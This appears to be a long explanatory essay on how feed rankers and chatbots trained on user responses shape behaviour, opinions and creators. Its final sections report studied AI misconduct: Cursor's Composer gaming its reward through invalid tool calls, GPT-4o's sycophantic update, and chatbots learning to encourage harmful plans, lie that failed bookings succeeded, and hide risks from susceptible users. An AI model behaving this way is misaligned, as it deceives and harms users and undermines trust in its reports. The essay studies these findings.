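Guess and colleagues found that switching Facebook and Instagram users to a time-ordered feed changed what they saw and reduced the time they spent, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarization. Their experiment only switched the ranking off, so the result agrees with the half of the X experiment that also switched it off, and it is little evidence of what the ranking had done to users when they first joined. Switching Facebook's ranking on for people who had never had it would be much more informative, but few such people exist.

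The X result doesn't show that Facebook's ranking had changed anyone's politics either, since the two platforms differ in their owners, content and users. Gauthier and colleagues also mention studies on Meta's platforms which found that like-minded content and greater exposure to political news had no effect on attitudes. In other experiments, people left Facebook altogether. Leaving reduced political polarization in 2018. Around the 2020 election it reduced net votes for Trump, but the effect didn't reach the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. These results fit the explanation about followed accounts, because leaving a platform removes those accounts too.

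Studies of YouTube's recommendations and Google's search engine found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see mostly one political side. This counts against the idea that recommenders generally trap people in one camp, but it doesn't show whether feeds change opinions. A feed with some posts from both sides could still change them, as X's did, and a one-sided feed might not.

### A shift without a motive

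The X experiment shows that a feed can change political opinions, but Russell's claim also requires that the change helped the ranker and that training or testing favoured it for that reason. The experiment provides no evidence of this. If conservative posts got more responses that summer, X's ranker would have promoted them and some readers would have changed their minds, even if X gained nothing from the change. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi interprets the result this way, as a by-product of ranking for attention, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

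Engagement and conservative opinions rose together, but the same posts may have caused both. Selected influence would mean that people became more engaged because their opinions had changed, and that the extra engagement had affected X's choice of ranker.

Some of the details also fit Russell's account poorly. A feed that polarizes people to make them predictable should push Democrats to the left and Republicans to the right, as the simulated recommender did. On X, the effect seems to have been concentrated among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. The sample was too small to compare the groups reliably, though. Hostility between the parties didn't rise either, but the ranked feed did promote activists from the reader's own side more strongly, for both groups. Elon Musk's preferences may also have had an influence, but an earlier study found that the ranking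 already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, long before he bought the company.

People's clicks can become more extreme without anyone changing their mind. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026), hundreds of participants chose from ranked lists of news articles. A click raised an article's popularity by 1, and a click followed by a "highlight" (similar to a like) raised it by 1 + η. People with extreme views highlighted more often. Suppose they highlight 10 percent of the articles they click, moderates highlight 2 percent, and η is 100. An extreme reader's click then adds 11 points on average, and a moderate's adds 3.

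The articles that extreme readers prefer therefore rise to the top of the list, where moderates click them more often because people tend to click whatever is near the top. In the experiment, a ranking that rewarded highlights and gave left, centre and right readers separate lists made the clicked articles more extreme and the two sides further apart than a neutral ranking did. D'Ignazi and colleagues did not measure lasting changes in opinion. Their result could easily look like radicalization in the platform's logs, so a change in clicks is poor evidence of a preference shift unless everyone is choosing from the same list.

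### Measuring the power to steer

A platform can gain from steering its users only if it can move them, and performative power measures how far it can. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, uses traffic forecasts as an example. A navigation service that publishes predicted delays also changes which roads drivers take, and its performative power is the size of that change. Hardt and colleagues define it as

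P = maximum over changes f of the average over users u of E[distance(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is the behaviour of interest under the present system, z_f(u) is what that behaviour would be after the company made change f, and E is the expected value. The measure depends on which changes and behaviour the investigator chooses. For a feed, z could be minutes of political video watched or answers to an opinion survey.

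Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how much power Google's search engine has over what people click. They had in mind an antitrust case about Google's shopping results. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that secretly rearranged some of their search results, and it recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving the top result down one place reduced its clicks by 42 percent. If people click the top result in 40 percent of searches, that is a drop of about 17 percentage points, so Google's power over those clicks is at least that large. It could be larger, because power is defined by the most effective change available and the researchers tried only a few.

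This is a large effect on behaviour, but not a change in preferences. People clicked different items because the order had changed, and would presumably return to their old habits if it changed back. The X experiment is closer to Russell's concern. For people who had been using the time-ordered feed, X's power over political attitudes was at least 0.12 standard deviations. The average size of individual changes may have been larger, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in a mean.

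Hardt and colleagues also prove a limit on what steering can achieve. Consider a company that wants accurate predictions and simply fits its model to past data. Its error once the model is in use satisfies

Error ≤ lowest error achievable with steering + 4LP

where L is the most the error can change per unit of change in behaviour. With L = 1 and P = 0.01, steering can reduce the error by at most 0.04. The result applies to prediction, but Hardt and colleagues say that the distinction between learning and steering carries over to other goals. A small P would therefore be good evidence against Russell's claim for a particular platform. A large P would only show that the platform could gain by steering, since the measure doesn't depend on what the company is trying to do or whether it succeeds.

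### An experiment that could tell them apart

Kasirzadeh and Evans give a precise version of the commenter's test. They say a recommender exploits its influence if, in some situation, it makes a recommendation that it wouldn't have made after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect later preferences. Nobody can stop a feed from influencing real people, but a platform could exclude the effects of that influence when it scores a ranker.

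A platform could train two kinds of ranker from the same starting point, each on its own random group of users. Both would earn reward for the immediate response and for engagement over the following month. For the linked ranker, the later engagement would come from the user who saw the recommendation. For the unlinked ranker, it would come from a similar user who had an ordinary feed, so this part of the reward would not reflect the effects of the ranker's own recommendations. Krueger and colleagues tried a related method, which moved learners between copies of the environment so that none benefited from its own influence. It worked in their simple games but failed in the news simulation, so the platform would first have to check that the unlinked ranker's recommendations did not affect its later reward.

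Engineers would also have to choose both rankers' settings without looking at long-term results, or the launch loop could restore the link. And the platform would need several separately trained rankers of each kind, since any two rankers differ somewhat by chance.

The platform would then freeze the rankers and assign new users to a linked ranker, an unlinked one or a list of popular posts. After three months, it would show everyone the same randomly chosen posts and ask them the same survey questions, much as Google showed both of its test groups the same ads. It would also have to follow up with people who had stopped using the app, because if a ranker merely drove moderates away, its remaining users would look more extreme although nobody had changed.

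| Result on the shared posts and questions | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All groups respond alike | The rankers only matched people with what they already liked |
| Both ranker groups differ from the popularity group by the same amount and in the same way | A side effect of ranking |
| The linked group has shifted further, towards tastes that bring more engagement | Selected influence |

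The last pattern would need a further check, because a linked ranker could also learn harmless ways to keep people coming back, such as offering more variety. The clearest sign of selected influence would be recommendations that reduce engagement at first and precede a change in taste, like the right-wing posts that the simulated recommender showed to left-wing users. The platform could look for these by comparing what the linked and unlinked rankers recommend to the same person.

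Detecting a shift as large as the one on X would take about 1,100 survey answers per group. The difference between the linked and unlinked groups might be much smaller, and detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations would take 40,000 answers per group. If 5 percent of users answer, the platform would have to ask 800,000 people in each group. A large platform could do that easily, but outside researchers could not. Because the experiment deliberately trains a ranker that may learn to change people, it could use tastes in music or sport instead of politics, with the users' consent.

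A linked ranker that learned nothing from the month of later engagement would support Groff's view that noise swamps the gains from changing people. The finding would apply only to that horizon and amount of data, so the platform would need to repeat the experiment if it lengthened the horizon or got better at tracing later engagement to particular posts.

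## Checking how creators adjust to the ranking

A ranker can choose only among posts that exist, so it can raise engagement further if creators make more of what it rewards. Holdback tests, which keep some users on the old ranker, can't detect this gain because both rankers choose from the same posts. Time in the app could rise for both groups while the measured difference between them stays the same.

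To illustrate what a platform could gain, Boutilier and colleagues imagine a recommender that can make any creator produce anything. It would use what it knows about all its users to find posts that many would like but nobody has made, then assign creators to make them. A real platform can't give such orders, and each creator knows only a small part of the audience. Giving some posts more views than others is a crude substitute for assigning them.

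A creator usually posts a video, reads its statistics, and makes the next one more like whatever worked. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) notes that popular YouTubers can see who watched, how viewers found the video and what drove engagement, and can also copy other creators. Small creators learn less from their own statistics. If two videos get 1,000 views each, a like rate of 3 percent is hard to tell from one of 4 percent, because chance alone typically produces differences of about 0.8 percentage points. Small creators probably learn more by copying other people's hits.

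This resembles natural selection, since posts vary, the ranker spreads some more widely than others, and copies inherit features of the successful ones. But unlike genetic mutations, creators' changes are deliberate. Creators can borrow an idea from someone in an unrelated field, react to an announced change before it takes effect, or refuse to copy a successful post that embarrasses them. Planning probably speeds up the loop, but it also lets mistaken theories spread, such as the belief that one report on X cancels 468 likes.

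### What models of competition predict

Hron and colleagues model creators who compete for a fixed amount of attention. Each creator chooses an embedding for their post, and the recommender shows the post to a given user with probability

P(shown) = e^(match/τ) / sum of e^(match/τ) over all creators' posts

The match between a user and a post is the product of their embeddings. The temperature τ controls exploration. At a low τ, the recommender nearly always shows the best match, and raising τ spreads views more evenly.

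Suppose half the users have the embedding (1, 0) and half have (0, 1). Nine creators make posts for everyone, at (0.71, 0.71), and a tenth is deciding whether to join them or specialize in the first group. Joining them gets a tenth of the views. Specializing gets 34 percent at τ = 0.1, but only 9 percent at τ = 1, where the feed explores more. Hron and colleagues show that more exploration pushes creators towards broadly appealing posts, and less pushes them to specialize. A platform that explores to find variety could therefore end up with less of it. The result assumes that creators know everything about the audience and fully control their posts' embeddings, which Hron and colleagues call the least realistic part.

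*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) focuses on the cost of making posts. In its model, a post's cost is the length of its embedding raised to a power β, and each user sees only the best match. With the same two groups, a post that scores 1 with one group costs 1, and one that scores 1 with both costs 2^(β/2). Pleasing both groups wins twice as many users, so it is worth the cost only if β is at most 2. Above that, creators specialize and can profit because they face less competition. The model assumes that each creator makes a single post and that the platform knows every user's tastes perfectly.

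Creators can also raise engagement without making anything better. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, let each creator combine quality with tricks such as sensational headlines. One version of the model is

Viewer's benefit = quality − tricks + 1

Engagement = quality + tricks

Creator's cost = quality + g × tricks

where g, the cost of tricks, is less than 1. The platform shows the post with the most engagement, its creator earns 1, and the viewer leaves if the benefit is negative. The cheapest way to win is to use tricks up to the point where the viewer would leave, and then add just enough quality to keep them. At g = 0.1, a post with 1.5 of tricks and 0.5 of quality gets an engagement of 2 for a cost of 0.65. Getting there by quality alone would cost 2, twice what the winner earns. This is why Immorlica and colleagues find that posts with more tricks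 also tend to have more quality.

With two creators competing this way, the viewer's average benefit is about 0.003. If the platform picked posts at random, neither creator would use tricks or invest in quality, and the viewer's benefit would be 1. Raising g to 0.5 lowers the average quality of the winning post from 0.52 to 0.14, because creators use fewer tricks and need less quality to make up for them. The viewer's benefit still rises slightly, to 0.08. The random feed does this well only because the example assumes that a post made without effort is worth 1. If such a post were worth nothing, the viewer would get no benefit from the random feed.

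Immorlica and colleagues tested the link between tricks and quality using tweets rated by 1,730 survey participants. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the time-ordered one. But likes are a form of engagement, so using them to measure quality assumes much of what the test was supposed to show.

### What publishers and parties said they changed

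Milli and colleagues' model predicts that creators put effort into producing each response in proportion to its weight divided by the difficulty of producing it artificially. Facebook greatly raised the weight of comments and reshares in 2018, which should therefore have led to more posts that start arguments.

Some publishers and political parties said the ranking change influenced what they posted. Hagey and Horwitz describe an email that autumn in which BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". A BuzzFeed list of things white people say had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of which criticized the list or argued about race, while its posts about animals and self-care had trouble getting noticed. In Poland, one party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that the change had led it to shift from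 an even split of positive and negative posts to 80 percent negative. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks, but "you use what works".

These people had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of 2018, and a party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its tone. The Washington Post (2021) asked Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, to check the Polish parties' posts. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had become more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. Neither pattern fits the account given to Facebook, although the party that gave it was unnamed and the analysis covered only official pages.

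The incentive seems to have changed. The analysis for the Post found that a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before 2018, but that negative posts became more likely to get many shares afterwards. About 14 months after the change, Nieman Lab covered a report by the tracking company NewsWhip, which found that articles on abortion, religion and guns had risen on Facebook. Nieman Lab cautioned that they might have risen without the change. Both findings are about which posts got a response, so they are weak evidence of what publishers and parties chose to make.

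### Responses to payments, titles and rankings

The clearest measurement of creators changing their subjects comes from a change in payment. YouTube allowed more ad breaks in videos at least ten minutes long, and in November 2015 it launched a new tool for adding them. *Advertising and Content Differentiation* (Kerkhof, 2024) used the ten-minute threshold to study over a million videos by more than 15,000 German YouTubers. Being able to show more ads led them to cut their production of mainstream content by about 20 percentage points and move into niches. Kerkhof's explanation is that viewers will switch to a similar channel if it has fewer ads, so a YouTuber with few close competitors can show more. The response was large, but creators may find a change in ranking harder to notice than a change in payment, and its effect on their income is less certain.

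Tests of ranking changes have mostly measured how many creators are active. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024) reports a three-week live test of a ranking method that takes creators' incentives into account. The number of active creators with more than 1,000 followers was 0.2 percent lower in the first week, then 0.24 percent higher in the second and 0.48 percent higher in the third, which suggests three weeks was too short. Users also saw 0.71 percent more topics. The researchers think creators had begun to make more posts for niche audiences, but the new ranking could also have increased the number of topics by showing users different posts from those that already existed.

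Engineers at the short-video app Kwai had the same difficulty. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes their system, which encourages creators by finding 200 suitable viewers for each new video. They wanted to increase the number of creators active each day, but that number rises so gradually that a single experiment rarely shows the increase.

Creators can change titles and thumbnails much faster than they can change subjects. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) describes a new thumbnail format that made no significant difference in tests before launch, but the main metrics rose in both phases of the launch. Creators may have redone their thumbnails to suit the format, or the ranker may have begun to favour videos that looked good in it.

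Creators can also test thumbnails on live viewers. YouTube, for example, lets a creator upload up to three thumbnails for a video, shows them to different viewers, and compares the resulting watch time. This gives creators a small launch loop of their own, but only popular creators have a large enough audience to use it. If 4 percent of people who see a thumbnail click on it, reliably detecting a 10 percent relative difference in click rate takes about 38,000 people per version. Thumbnails matter little in a feed that plays each video automatically, so creators there would have to test the first few seconds instead.

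### Candidates made by AI

AI tools reduce the work of producing each version. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) mentions TikTok's Symphony Assistant, which writes and refines scripts, and YouTube's Dream Screen, which helps people make Shorts. *The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms* (2024) describes an experiment that offered AI-written titles to about a million video producers and compared their audiences with those of a similar number of others.

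Adding more candidates improves a ranker's picks only slightly, as the figures for delivered bits showed, but a video made to fit one viewer could help much more. Suppose it raised that viewer's response by half a standard deviation over the best pick from a million videos. If score and response had a correlation of 0.3, the ranker would need a pool of about 18 billion ordinary videos to match that. The half standard deviation is an assumption, and this calculation doesn't establish whether a generator can achieve it for real viewers.

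Boutilier and colleagues thought it "not far-fetched" that a recommender might one day generate content itself, and Kuaishou now generates ads to fit users' inferred interests. But when a video is made for one person, the ranker has no earlier viewers' reactions to learn from. The platform would have to learn from many generated videos which styles and subjects work, and its predictions for any one video might be less accurate.

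AI also makes it easy to copy winners repeatedly. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *CHASE*, using documents from six areas, including retail, books and news. In each of 20 rounds, one language model ranked the documents, and a statistical model picked out five features that distinguished the top tenth. Another language model then rewrote about 29 percent of the remaining documents to have more of those features. A third model judged quality.

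At the start, documents that resembled the winners also tended to be better. This correlation weakened in all six areas, by 0.068 on average, although it remained positive. In the three areas where Gao and colleagues also tried rewriting towards randomly chosen features, the correlation fell by less or not at all. The documents didn't generally get worse, and those about retail improved. Copying mainly made the winning features a less reliable sign of quality. The ranker in the simulation never changed, whereas a real feed would retrain on viewers' responses and might correct some of this. The rounds don't correspond to days or weeks, so the simulation can't show how fast a real pool would change.

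An assessor should ask a platform what share of uploads and what share of viewing time AI-made videos account for. If they made up 40 percent of uploads but 5 percent of viewing time, AI would mostly be adding candidates that the ranker rejects. Comparing engagement per view is misleading, because the ranker shows only the AI-made videos it predicts will do well. It would be fairer to compare AI-made and other videos that the platform shows to randomly chosen users.

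### Whether new posts move after a ranking change

An assessor who wants to know whether creators adjust should count what they publish, because a new ranking changes what users see even if no creator reacts. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) comes close to such a test. It uses 193 million posts from a sample of the public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed, and compares the posts made after Facebook's 2018 change with a forecast based on earlier years. The political share of posts was 15.5 percent above the forecast over the first year and 22.1 percent above it over four years, while the number of political posts hardly changed.

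Zaman and colleagues conclude that Facebook had filtered out non-political posts. But their data show what pages published, regardless of what the feed did with it, so the pages must have been publishing fewer non-political posts than forecast. If 18 percent of posts would otherwise have been political, a drop of about 16 percent in non-political posts would account for the first year's rise. On this reading, the mix became more political because pages published fewer other posts, not because they published more political ones. However, the study has no comparison group, and the four years include two national elections and a pandemic, so the ranking may not be the whole cause.

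A platform could run a better test by introducing a ranking change in some countries several months before others. Splitting creators within one country would work less well, because those who gained views would take them from the rest. The platform should classify new posts the same way throughout and measure the mix of posts every week for at least a year. It should also separate creators who changed what they make from those who posted less, quit or joined.

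Outsiders can run a smaller test on X, whose published weights count copying a post's link 40 times as much as a like. If creators respond to what they know about the ranking, posts that ask readers to copy the link should have become more common within weeks of the August release, even if the ranking stayed the same.

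## Applying the tests to language models trained on user responses

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, does the work of both a feed's ranker and its creators because it writes its own output. Training it on users' responses therefore changes both what there is to choose from and what gets chosen. A new style can reach all the model's users with the next update, without any creator having to notice a hit and copy it.

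### From picking to writing

The chat app Chai, whose bots play friends, mentors and fictional characters, once used a method halfway between the two. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model that wrote four replies to each message. A smaller reward model predicted how engaging each reply would be, and the user saw only the one with the highest prediction. The language model was not trained on user responses, and the reward model was in effect a ranker choosing from a pool of four.

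A pool of four replies provides 2 nominal bits, compared with about 20 for a pool of a million videos. Enlarging the pool is expensive because the language model has to write every candidate while the user waits. Chai stayed with four replies. Going to 16 lengthened conversations by a further 13.6 percent but quadrupled the cost of writing the replies. In a separate test, each added second of delay shortened conversations by about 3 percent.

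Training the model that writes the replies avoids this limit, because its parameters keep what earlier rounds selected. Suppose engineers have a model write many replies, keep the top sixteenth by score, and train the model until it writes only replies of that kind. They then repeat the process with the new model. After one round, a typical reply is one that the original model would have written 1 time in 16, and after five rounds, about once in a million. That is 20 nominal bits, although nobody has compared a million replies to any one message.

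Real training falls short of this, partly because scores are noisy and partly because engineers hold it back on purpose. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe AdLlama, a Meta model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. Meta trained it to maximize

Predicted score − β × distance from the original model − α × length

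The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable a text is under the trained model than under the original, averaged over the trained model's own texts. With base-2 logarithms, five perfect rounds would produce a distance of 20 bits, so β limits how much selection can build up during training. The limit matters because a language model can generate text that its reward model overrates, whereas a ranker can promote an overrated post only if one is already in the pool.

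### How much feedback the models get

Anyone who sees a video in a feed has to stay or leave, but a chatbot's user doesn't have to rate a reply. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) reports that users of Meta's assistant, Meta AI, put a heart on about one message in a thousand. A response that rare carries at most 0.011 bits per message, compared with up to 0.88 bits for whether a viewer watched a video for five seconds. Meta's engineers trained a reward model on 100,000 messages with hearts and 900,000 without. At one heart per thousand messages, it takes about 100 million messages to collect 100,000 hearts.

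Passive responses are far more plentiful. Chai recorded whether the user wrote back and whether they asked for a different reply, so every reply produced a label. It collected 50 million examples. Training the reward model on ten times as much data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, and the gain was still growing at 24 million examples. Making the reward model ten times larger added only 5 points.

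AdLlama's large volume of user responses came from existing Facebook ads. Advertisers had long tested several human-written texts with the same picture and audience. Jiang and colleagues used about 5.5 million of these texts, each with at least 2,000 views, for a total of at least 11 billion views. They formed 7 million pairs of texts and trained a reward model to predict which text in each pair had the higher click rate.

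On new pairs, the reward model picked the text with the higher click rate about 57 percent of the time. If scores and click rates are normally distributed, that implies a correlation of about 0.22 between them, close to the rough figure for ad clicks in the Monolith paper. Some of the error probably comes from noise in the labels. If two texts each have a true click rate of 3 percent and 2,000 views, their measured rates will typically differ by nearly a fifth by chance alone.

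The coding tool Cursor has a much faster loop. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer, its coding model, on users' reactions. Cursor first used the method on Tab, a model that suggests code for users to accept or ignore. In each cycle, Cursor turns recent interactions into rewards, updates all the model's parameters, and runs automatic tests to check that the new version is no worse. A cycle takes about five hours, and users usually react to an edit within an hour. Because the loop is so fast, most of the data comes from the current model or one very close to it, so Cursor avoids much of the reweighting that YouTube's engineers needed for old logs.

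Each cycle uses billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), but the token count overstates the amount of feedback. If one exchange takes 50,000 tokens, 5 billion tokens come from only 100,000 exchanges. The short-video app in the sleep-reminder experiment shows 100,000 videos in about a twentieth of a second. Jackson and colleagues describe their training signal as noisy and say that progress requires large batches.

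### What the training added

Irvine and colleagues tested three versions of Chai's reward model on separate groups of new users for 30 days. The table compares each version to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
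| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Chai normally compared reward models by conversation length over about twelve hours. The first version would have won on that measure, although it did the least to bring people back. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points each, so the gap between the first two versions is suggestive but not conclusive. The gap fits the result of Facebook's notification experiment, in which visits first moved in the opposite direction to the long-term effect.

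Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks in early 2024 on 34,849 American advertisers. About half got AdLlama, and the rest got a model trained to imitate a curated set of ads. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7 percent, from about 3.1 to 3.3 percent of views, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 13 percent. Better writing may not account for all the gain. Advertisers pick which suggestions to use, and those with AdLlama created 18.5 percent more variations for about the same number of ads, so Facebook's ad system had more texts to choose from for each ad.

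For Meta AI, Han and colleagues trained one chatbot with a small weight on predicted hearts and another with three times that weight, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7 percent with the smaller weight and 28 percent with the larger. Hearts are so rare that the 28 percent rise means one more heart per 3,600 messages. With a million prompts per version, the test could reliably detect only changes of about 13 percent or more. Detecting the 0.2 percent changes that operators of large feeds look for would take 4 billion prompts per version.

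Engineers can partly make up for this by using the reward model to score responses internally. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But Meta had not trained those versions to get hearts, and the predictions could become much less reliable for a model trained to score well on them.

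In Cursor's live test, users kept the model's edits 2.28 percent more often and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The new version was also 10.3 percent faster. Chai's test with added delays suggests that speed alone can change how people respond, so the training may account for only part of the improvement.

These gains are mostly much larger than those from a typical feed launch, but some of the baselines were easier to beat. AdLlama replaced a model that had never been trained on clicks, and Chai's baseline had no selection. Large feeds made their first gains over baselines like these years ago.

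A live test also captures more of a language model's gain than of a ranker's. Each group of chatbot users gets text from its own model, so the result includes the effect of any new style the model has learned. Tests of rankers miss changes in what creators make.

### How the scores went wrong

People often put a heart on the message that ends a pleasant conversation. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. When Meta trained models with a weight on hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent to 2 percent with the smaller weight and 2.8 percent with the larger. In one conversation, the model trained with the larger weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish. Helpfulness scores fell by 4 percent with the smaller weight and 16 percent with the larger, and both versions asked about half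 as many follow-up questions as before.

Chai's reward for getting the user to write back would have discouraged these goodbyes. Training can therefore lead a chatbot to prolong conversations or to end them early, depending on which user response the engineers count.

AdLlama's predicted click rate kept rising during training, but the text eventually became repetitive or irrelevant. The engineers used human ratings and a second reward model trained on different data to pick an earlier version.

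When training its Composer model, Cursor's engineers discarded examples in which the model used a tool incorrectly, for instance with an invalid command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it would probably fail, because a discarded failure brought no penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

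Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, because people who need working code complain when they don't get it. Synthetic tasks don't remove the problem. Cursor trained its later model, Composer 2.5, on 25 times as many of them as Composer 2, and reported unexpected reward hacking there too. But complaints protect against a trick only if users dislike the result. Both of Composer's tricks exploited the way responses were scored and gave users nothing they wanted.

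In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably made the shift larger.

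In a live test, users seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' response. It completed the launch on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. In a statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

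OpenAI gave no figures for how much each change contributed, so the case is only weak evidence about the effect of training on thumbs ratings. It is better evidence about the launch loop, because real users in a short test favoured the model, whatever had made it flattering.

### Whether models learn to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a chatbot on users' ratings could teach it to manipulate people. The researchers had language models play the users, because testing on real users would have been expensive and perhaps unethical. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. According to the researchers' forum post of the same title, each round simulated thousands of conversations. They treated the top sixteenth by user rating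 as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model on both.

The researchers set up four situations in which harmful replies could earn high ratings, and harmful behaviour grew within a few rounds in all of them.

| Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|
| A user wants support for a harmful plan, such as taking drugs | To encourage the plan |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool always fails | To say that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
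| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| A user asks a political question | To agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme |

Only the third situation is close to the selected influence Russell describes, because there the chatbot earned better ratings later by changing what the user did. In the first and fourth, it mostly gave people the approval they already wanted. The booking assistant deceived users about a fact. None of this required a long horizon, since each conversation had only one or two turns. Training over up to ten turns was unstable and didn't clearly increase the harm.

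Initially, every simulated user rewarded the harmful replies. The researchers then repeated the first situation with only 2 percent of users rewarding them. The chatbot learned to encourage the harmful plans of that 2 percent and gave everyone else appropriate advice. In the forum post, the researchers argue that the number of such examples probably matters more than their share. In a set of 100,000 hearts like Meta's, 2 percent would be 2,000 examples.

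The researchers' remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples hardly helped in the first situation, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data. When another language model removed harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of the trip, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change, and none when only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful behaviour.

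A critic on LessWrong called the paper overstated because the chatbot's input had described the susceptible users as gullible. The critic considered the study a toy demonstration and suggested the simple precaution of not letting the user be the rater. Micah Carroll, one of the two lead researchers, conceded that labelling the users had been a poor design choice. Carroll also admitted that the paper had misused the word "scheming" and had wrongly described one increase in sycophancy scores as small.

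But Carroll defended the main result, arguing that telling a model someone is gullible does not instruct it to manipulate them, and that safety training should initially make the model more careful with such a person. In follow-up runs without the label, chatbots still identified the susceptible users and learned the harmful behaviour slightly faster. Carroll agreed that more experiments were needed to test whether a model could find such users through conversation alone.

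The follow-up runs seem to answer the objection about labels. The objection about realism remains, because the researchers designed users who would reward harm, much as the feed simulations were built on the assumption that recommendations change tastes. The experiment is good evidence that training will produce a model that finds and exploits such users if they exist and the model can tell them apart. It can't show how many real users would give a thumbs-up to a reply that harms them, although OpenAI's experience suggests that flattery, at least, can win real users' approval.

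Williams and colleagues also cited a study in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real evaluators. That study now looks like weaker support, since Carroll later described going down a "rabbit hole" when trying to build on it. Newer evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can make models serve whoever scores them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and taught them that their grader wanted one thing and users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training were more likely to do what the grader wanted.

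*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also reports experiments with real people, covering public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India, some with real stakes for the participants. It measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from how much participants' beliefs and behaviour change. The separation is useful because a model could use these techniques often with little effect. The experiments can show how a finished model affects people, but finding out whether training on users' ratings caused those effects would require comparing models trained with and without the ratings.

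### Where the comparison with feeds holds

Counting responses probably understates how easily a language model can learn to please people. A ranker learns about people mostly from their responses, but a language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including flattery, sales talk and lies, before any user rates it. A few thousand ratings can make one of these styles more common in its output, though they would teach a new ranker very little.

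But that general knowledge doesn't seem to replace data on individuals. *Rushes* (2026) is a dataset of choices that volunteers from an Xbox testing programme made in a game. The choices followed patterns, but leading language models had difficulty predicting them. Knowing that people like praise may be enough to raise average ratings, but predicting which story a particular person will choose next still takes the kind of data feeds collect.

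The lessons about proxies and short tests apply directly to language models, because companies have seen both failures in models they tested on real users. So does the lesson about baselines, because a 28 percent gain in a rare reaction can be a tiny change in what users experience. Pool size matters less, because a language model writes its responses instead of selecting them from a pool. It is more useful to ask how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and how well the score still predicts users' responses at that distance.

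Claims that chatbots trained on user responses will change people's opinions or tastes rest much more on analogy. None of the company tests measured opinions. On X, the effect of ranking seemed to last because people had followed new accounts. Chatbot users have no list of followed accounts, though a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations might play a similar role. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

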